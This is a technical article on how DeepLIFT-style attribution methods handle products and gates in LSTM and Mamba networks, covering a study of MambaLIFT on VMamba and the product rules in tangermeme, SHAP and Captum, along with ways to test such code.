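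The repaired rules restore summation-to-delta. Kakati and Puhan checked the sum at 138 points in the smaller of two VMamba models and 194 in the larger. In double-precision arithmetic, the largest relative error was about $2 \times 10^{-15}$, which is rounding error. Compared with the output of the original single-precision models, the median error was between one and two parts in ten million. MambaLRP's scores should sum to the full logit, but they missed it by a median of 31 and 19 percent in the two models. Biases may account for much of that gap, so it doesn't measure the effect of the product rules alone.

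### Pixel flipping on VMamba

Kakati and Puhan evaluated the rankings with the same kind of flipping test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that they had not used to choose settings. They replaced pixels with the mean color, 10 percent of the image at a time.

| Method | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| MambaLIFT | 4.16 | 3.81 |
| MambaLRP | 3.88 | 3.72 |
| Integrated gradients, same references | 2.54 | 2.68 |
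| Gradient × input | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| Random ranking | 0.01 | 0.01 |

MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP is statistically significant on both models, but it largely disappears when the replacement pixels come from a blurred copy of the image. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is then 0.003 to 0.118 on the smaller model. On the larger model it is −0.029 to 0.087, and the two methods meet the study's criterion for equivalence.

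The lead also depends on settings unrelated to products. MambaLIFT's final version averages over four reference images of random noise. For convolutions, it replaces DeepLIFT's Linear rule with a rule adapted from LRP that gives extra weight to inputs that push the output in the direction it changed. A parameter $\gamma$ sets how much extra weight they get, and $\gamma = 0$ gives the Linear rule. The next table shows flipping scores for the smaller model on the 1,000 images that the team used to choose settings.

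| Reference | Integrated gradients | MambaLIFT, $\gamma = 0$ | MambaLIFT, $\gamma = 0.15$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean color | 0.32 | 2.05 | 3.75 |
| Blurred image | 2.11 | 2.76 | 3.74 |
| Four noise images | 2.52 | 2.79 | 4.10 |

MambaLRP, which has no reference, scored 1.89 with $\gamma = 0$ and 3.85 at its best setting. MambaLIFT roughly tied with it when using the mean color as its reference, scoring at most 3.83. MambaLIFT therefore leads on these images only with the noise references, and most of its margin over integrated gradients with the same references comes from the convolution rule. With the Linear rule, MambaLIFT scores 2.79 and integrated gradients 2.52. The test also ranks pixels by the absolute value of their scores, although interaction terms can change the sign of a contribution.

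DeepLIFT is usually faster than integrated gradients, but here it was slower. On the smaller model, it took 3.2 seconds to explain each image with all four references in one batch, compared with 0.19 seconds for integrated gradients with 30 steps and 0.06 seconds for MambaLRP. Kakati and Puhan attribute the slowness mainly to double-precision arithmetic and a separate backward pass for each reference, so a faster implementation may be possible.

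### Complete rules, different maps

Kakati and Puhan also changed the product rules one at a time and compared the resulting maps with those from the symmetric rules. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order.

| Change to the rules | Sum divided by target | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Split $\tau_t B_t u_t$ in two steps, two factors at a time | 1 | 0.995 to 0.997 |
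| Change its three factors in a fixed order | 1 | 0.83 to 0.85 |
| Carry the state back with the actual $\bar{A}_t$ | 1 | 0.94 |
| Carry the state back with the reference $\bar{A}_t$ | 1 | 0.54 |
| Drop all interaction terms of $\tau_t B_t u_t$ | −0.007 | 0.15 |

The grouping of the three factors hardly matters in practice, so using only the two-factor rule loses little. Their order matters more. In the recurrence, using the actual $\bar{A}_t$ as the state's multiplier assigns the interaction term to the memory, while using the reference value assigns it to the gate-like factor and produces a very different map. The backward pass applies this multiplier at every step of the scan, so a small difference in it can grow.

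Without the interaction terms of $\tau_t B_t u_t$, the contributions sum to slightly less than zero instead of to the change in the logit. In this network, the interaction terms therefore account for the whole net change that the method is supposed to explain.

The choice of reference affects the map more than most of these changes do. With the Linear rule for convolutions, the map for a mean-color reference had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with the map for a black reference, 0.22 with white and 0.26 with a single noise image. All of these maps are also complete, but each explains the change in output from a different reference.

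The study reports how much the maps from the alternative product rules differ, but not how well each rule does in the flipping test, so it doesn't establish whether the symmetric split is more faithful than a one-sided one.

### Resetting parts of the network

One might also expect a contribution to predict the effect of returning its source to its reference value. Kakati and Puhan tested this by resetting one mechanism in one block at a time while leaving the other computations unchanged. They compared the resulting drop in the logit with the relevance MambaLIFT had assigned to that mechanism.

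| Mechanism reset | Rank correlation between relevance and effect |
|---|---|
| Content $u_t$ entering the state | 0.29 |
| $\tau_t$ alone | 0.25 |
| $B_t$ alone | 0.13 |
| $C_t$ alone | −0.16 |
| All three selection parameters | −0.09 |
| Memory carried from earlier patches | −0.11 |

These figures are for the noise references. With the other references, no single-block correlation exceeded 0.39. Resetting the memory in every block at once changed the logit by an amount that matched the attribution equally poorly. MambaLIFT attributed 30 percent of the logit difference to memory, but the reset raised the logit by 29 percent of that difference instead of lowering it.

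The mismatch between relevance and effect appears when the changes are large enough for interactions to matter. The two agreed to within 0.14 percent when the reference was very close to the input, so a programming error is an unlikely explanation. In a single product, resetting either factor removes the whole interaction term, so no complete rule can match both effects when both factors have changed. This accounts for some of the mismatch within a block, and later layers can add more. Kakati and Puhan conclude that their decomposition accounts for the logit difference but doesn't estimate the effects of interventions.

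## What DeepLIFT software does with gates

People who run DeepLIFT on an LSTM rarely choose the rule for products, because it is built into the software. Some programs use the ordinary gradient for products without warning.

### Replacing gradients from a list

Most current DeepLIFT programs leave the network as it is and change only the backward pass. This is possible because DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is backpropagation with different slopes at the nonlinearities. The program replaces the gradient with the Rescale multiplier for a list of known operations and keeps the ordinary gradient for everything else. The ordinary gradient is correct for a weighted sum or a convolution because it equals the multiplier. For an unlisted nonlinearity or a product of two varying signals, it is wrong, but the program still finishes normally and returns plausible scores.

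The genomics library tangermeme treats every operation missing from its list as linear. *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, an undated article in its documentation, shows the resulting error in BPNet, a network that uses 2,114 letters of DNA to predict where the protein GATA2 binds. One of BPNet's outputs is a profile over 1,000 positions. The code reduces this profile to a single number by multiplying each position's logit by its softmax probability and summing the results. Both factors depend on the input, as they do at an LSTM's gates, and the custom layer that multiplies them isn't on the list. Across 20 shuffled references, the sum of the contributions differed from the output difference by 0.66 to 1.40. For the network's other output, a total count that involves no such product, the largest error was about 0.0000002.

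The faulty scores looked convincing because they highlighted the inserted GATA motif, as the corrected scores did, but they scored it too high. With a weaker version of the motif, the faulty scores still highlighted it and the corrected scores did not. The predicted profile barely responded to the weak motif, so the faulty scores suggested binding that the network had not predicted. Double counting would explain the high scores, because a position whose logit rises usually gains probability too, which makes most of the interaction terms positive.

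Registering the custom layer in tangermeme as a one-input nonlinearity reduced the errors to less than one in a million. The Rescale rule then assigns the whole change in each position's product to that position's logit, although the softmax makes each probability depend on all 1,000 logits. This works because the layer has a single input and an output of the same size. The product $f_t\,c_{t-1}$ in an LSTM has two separate inputs, so it needs its own rule.

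DeepLIFT's rules are harder to apply to built-in LSTM layers because PyTorch and TensorFlow can run an entire layer as one call to compiled code, known as a fused kernel, for speed. The sigmoids, tanhs and products are all computed inside that call, where the attribution program can't replace their gradients. If the call is not on the list, the whole layer keeps its ordinary gradient, and neither the Rescale rule nor the product rule is applied.

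### The original code and SHAP

The original DeepLIFT software avoids this kind of silent omission by rebuilding the network from DeepLIFT's own layers, each of which has its own rules. But the Kundaje Lab, which maintains the software, recommends a different program for networks that multiply varying signals together.

SHAP, a Python package for approximate Shapley values, includes a version of DeepLIFT called DeepExplainer. SHAP offers it under one name for both TensorFlow and PyTorch, but the two versions work at different levels. The TensorFlow version replaces the gradients of individual operations. In SHAP's *deep_tf.py*, from around the time of TensorFlow 2.4, the code for multiplication, division and matrix multiplication first determines which factors depend on the network's input. If only one does, the code treats the operation as linear and keeps the ordinary gradient. This is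 correct unless a fixed number is divided by a varying one, because such a quotient is not linear in its divisor. If both do, the contribution of the first factor to $f(a, b)$ is

$$C_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(a, b) - f(a^0, b)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(a, b^0) - f(a^0, b^0)\big],$$

and the second factor's contribution has the same form. For a product this is the symmetric rule, and the formula is also complete for division. Suppose $a$ rises from 2 to 6 and $b$ from 1 to 2, so $a/b$ rises from 2 to 3. The formula assigns 3 to $a$ and −2 to $b$, for a total of 1. The ordinary gradient assigns 2 and −1.5, for a total of 0.5.

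An LSTM that TensorFlow runs as separate multiplications can therefore get a complete explanation from this code. Newer versions of TensorFlow hide those multiplications inside a single call. GitHub's *WIP*, the record of an attempt to repair SHAP for TensorFlow LSTMs, was still open in June 2024. The developer found that every attribution came out as zero because TensorFlow exposed only that call. He had earlier reported that in two of the tests the sum was right for some inputs and wrong for others, and he could give no date for a solution. SHAP's documentation nevertheless includes an undated example, *Keras LSTM for IMDB Sentiment Classification*, that presents DeepExplainer as a simple way to explain such a model.

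The PyTorch version works with modules, the named building blocks of a PyTorch network. Its contributor, gabrieltseng, explained when proposing it that modules are coarser than PyTorch's own record of operations, but that this record no longer gave access to the values the method needs. A multiplication written directly in the code, as `a * b`, has no module of its own, so in the version first proposed it would keep its ordinary gradient, unlike a multiplication in the TensorFlow version.

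### Captum's new product rules

Captum also worked with modules at first. In February 2026, its documentation included a warning that the package cannot access the building blocks of PyTorch's built-in LSTMs, such as tanh and sigmoid, and a recommendation to build custom LSTMs instead. The warning was still there in June 2026, but by then the source code published alongside it could do much more with a custom LSTM.

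Captum's June source code intercepts individual function calls as well as modules while the network runs. It applies the Rescale rule to twelve one-input functions, including the sigmoid and tanh, and the symmetric rule to elementwise multiplication and division. For matrix multiplication, which attention layers use to combine varying signals, it computes each matrix's multiplier from the average of the other matrix's values in the two runs. According to a comment in the code, plain gradients "do not satisfy completeness when both operands differ from their baselines", and the split is the same as in SHAP's DeepExplainer.

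It is unclear which release first included these rules. piwheels' *captum*, a package listing, dates version 0.8.0 to March 27, 2025 and version 0.9.0 to April 17, 2026, but the June source has no version number. Users can check their own copy by searching `deep_lift.py` for `_DeepLiftTensorBinaryOp`, the class that contains the rule for products.

The built-in LSTM is still excluded because the June source has no rule for the call that runs it. In the one-step LSTM cell from the earlier sections, the output rises by 0.555, and the only input should receive all of that increase. The table gives the score that each version's rules produce for this input.

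| How the cell is written | Captum with modules only | Captum, June 2026 source |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in LSTM | 0.409 | 0.409 |
| Custom, with sigmoid and tanh as function calls | 0.409 | 0.555 |
| Custom, with sigmoid and tanh as separate modules | 1.049 | 0.555 |

With the older code, building a custom LSTM, as advised, could thus make the total worse, because doing so corrected the saturated gates but not the double counting. In the June source, function calls are also safer for sequences of several steps, because a cell that uses the same sigmoid module at every step triggers Captum's error for repeated modules.

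The new rules depend on a rough test of whether a tensor (an array of numbers) holds values from both runs. Captum stacks the actual inputs and the references in one batch, so the code checks that both factors carry gradients and that their first dimensions are equal and even. If a model puts time steps in the first dimension, a sequence with an even number of steps passes this test. The code then compares the first half of the sequence with the second half, instead of the input with the reference.

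A trainable weight matrix can pass the test too. Suppose a batch has 16 examples with 32 features each, and a custom cell multiplies its input directly by such a matrix. The doubled batch and the matrix both have 32 rows, so the code averages the matrix's top and bottom halves as if they came from the two runs. Changing the batch size would remove this error.

None of these newer programs offers RevealCancel. Captum will add it in a later release, according to its documentation. SHAP's TensorFlow code includes a note that it does not use the rule, and tangermeme, whose implementation is based on Captum's, describes only the Rescale rule. Users who want RevealCancel need the original DeepLIFT software or the R package innsight.

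### Checking the sum

The first check compares the sum of the contributions with the output difference. SHAP's TensorFlow code stops with an error if the two differ by 0.01 or more, tangermeme prints a warning and continues, and Captum reports the difference only on request.

The comparison should use one reference at a time, because errors of opposite sign can cancel when averaged over all the references, as in SHAP's check. It should also use the multipliers before any later adjustment. Genomics researchers often adjust them because each position in a DNA sequence can hold only one letter, and Captum calculates its error after this adjustment. In the BPNet example, Captum reported errors between −2.3 and −3.8 for the count output, although the unadjusted contributions were correct to six decimal places. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, must be off so that both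 runs use the same network.

In tangermeme's tests on the count output, rounding alone caused errors of around $10^{-7}$ on a CPU and up to about $10^{-4}$ on a GPU. A missing rule usually produces errors above 0.01. The size of an error has to be judged relative to the output, since an error of 0.0001 matters little for a prediction of 0.5 but a great deal for one of 0.0002. Repeating the calculation in double precision helps to distinguish the two causes, because it shrinks rounding errors (to about $10^{-16}$ in the same tests) but does not remove errors from a missing rule.

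The check can also detect a missing rule. When tangermeme's author switched off the rule for ReLUs in another DNA network, the errors rose from less than 0.001 to between 1.8 and 12.1.

### Testing one operation at a time

If the sum is wrong, the next step is to find the operation responsible. Kakati and Puhan tested each basic operation of their VMamba program first, then one step of the recurrence, a full scan, whole blocks and finally the classifier. In a finished program, one can also work backward from the output and add up the contributions at each complete layer. The fault lies between the first layer where the total changes and the layer checked just before it.

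One can test how the software handles a product by comparing its contributions with values calculated by hand. For the rectangle whose sides grow from 2 to 5 and from 3 to 4, contributions of 10.5 and 3.5 indicate the symmetric rule, while 12 and 5 indicate the ordinary gradient.

The test should include a factor that does not change, because the programs depart from the symmetric rule in that case. SHAP's TensorFlow code and Captum calculate the multiplier by dividing the contribution of $a$ by $\Delta a$, which the rule does not require, so they need a special case when $\Delta a$ is zero. SHAP's code then sets the multiplier to 0, while Captum sets it to the ordinary gradient, $b$.

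Suppose $a = 1 + i_1 - i_2$ and both inputs rise from 0 to 1, so $a$ stays at 1. A third input raises $b$ from 0 to 2. The product $ab$ rises by 2, and all three methods assign that 2 to $b$, but they differ in what they pass back through $a$.

| Method | Multiplier of $a$ | Contribution of $i_1$ | Contribution of $i_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric rule | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Captum, June 2026 source | 2 | 2 | −2 |
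| SHAP, TensorFlow code | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions of $i_1$ and $i_2$ cancel in every row, so the total is always correct. If $a$ had changed by a tiny amount that was still above the threshold below which each program treats a difference as zero, both programs would have used a multiplier of about 1. Their scores for $i_1$ and $i_2$ therefore jump at the threshold, even though the network's output barely changes.

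### A planted fault that leaves the sum intact

Kakati and Puhan added four faults to their program to test whether their checks would catch them. They swapped scan directions, left out two of the paths that carry content, ran the backward pass of the scan in single precision, and gave the SiLU nonlinearity a wrong derivative for inputs that had not changed. The checks caught all four. As with the unchanged factor above, the wrong derivative produced a wrong multiplier, which altered the inputs' individual scores but not their total.

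The test that revealed this fault sets the reference to $x^0 = x - \varepsilon v$, where $v$ is a random direction, and shrinks $\varepsilon$ toward zero. As the reference approaches the actual input, the multipliers should approach the ordinary gradient, which the program can compute separately.

This test should cover differences on both sides of the threshold below which the program switches to a derivative. Captum's June source contains handwritten derivatives for its twelve one-input functions and uses them only below that threshold. A mistake in one of them would be the same kind of fault that Kakati and Puhan planted. The test would also expose the zero multiplier in SHAP's TensorFlow code. Captum's choice for an unchanged factor is the ordinary gradient, so only the hand-worked product exposes it.

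Some rules fail the gradient test by design. The gate-as-constant rule always gives the gate a multiplier of zero, although the gradient with respect to the gate is usually not zero. MambaLIFT's convolution rule also does not approach the gradient when it gives extra weight to some inputs, so Kakati and Puhan set the extra weight to zero for the test.
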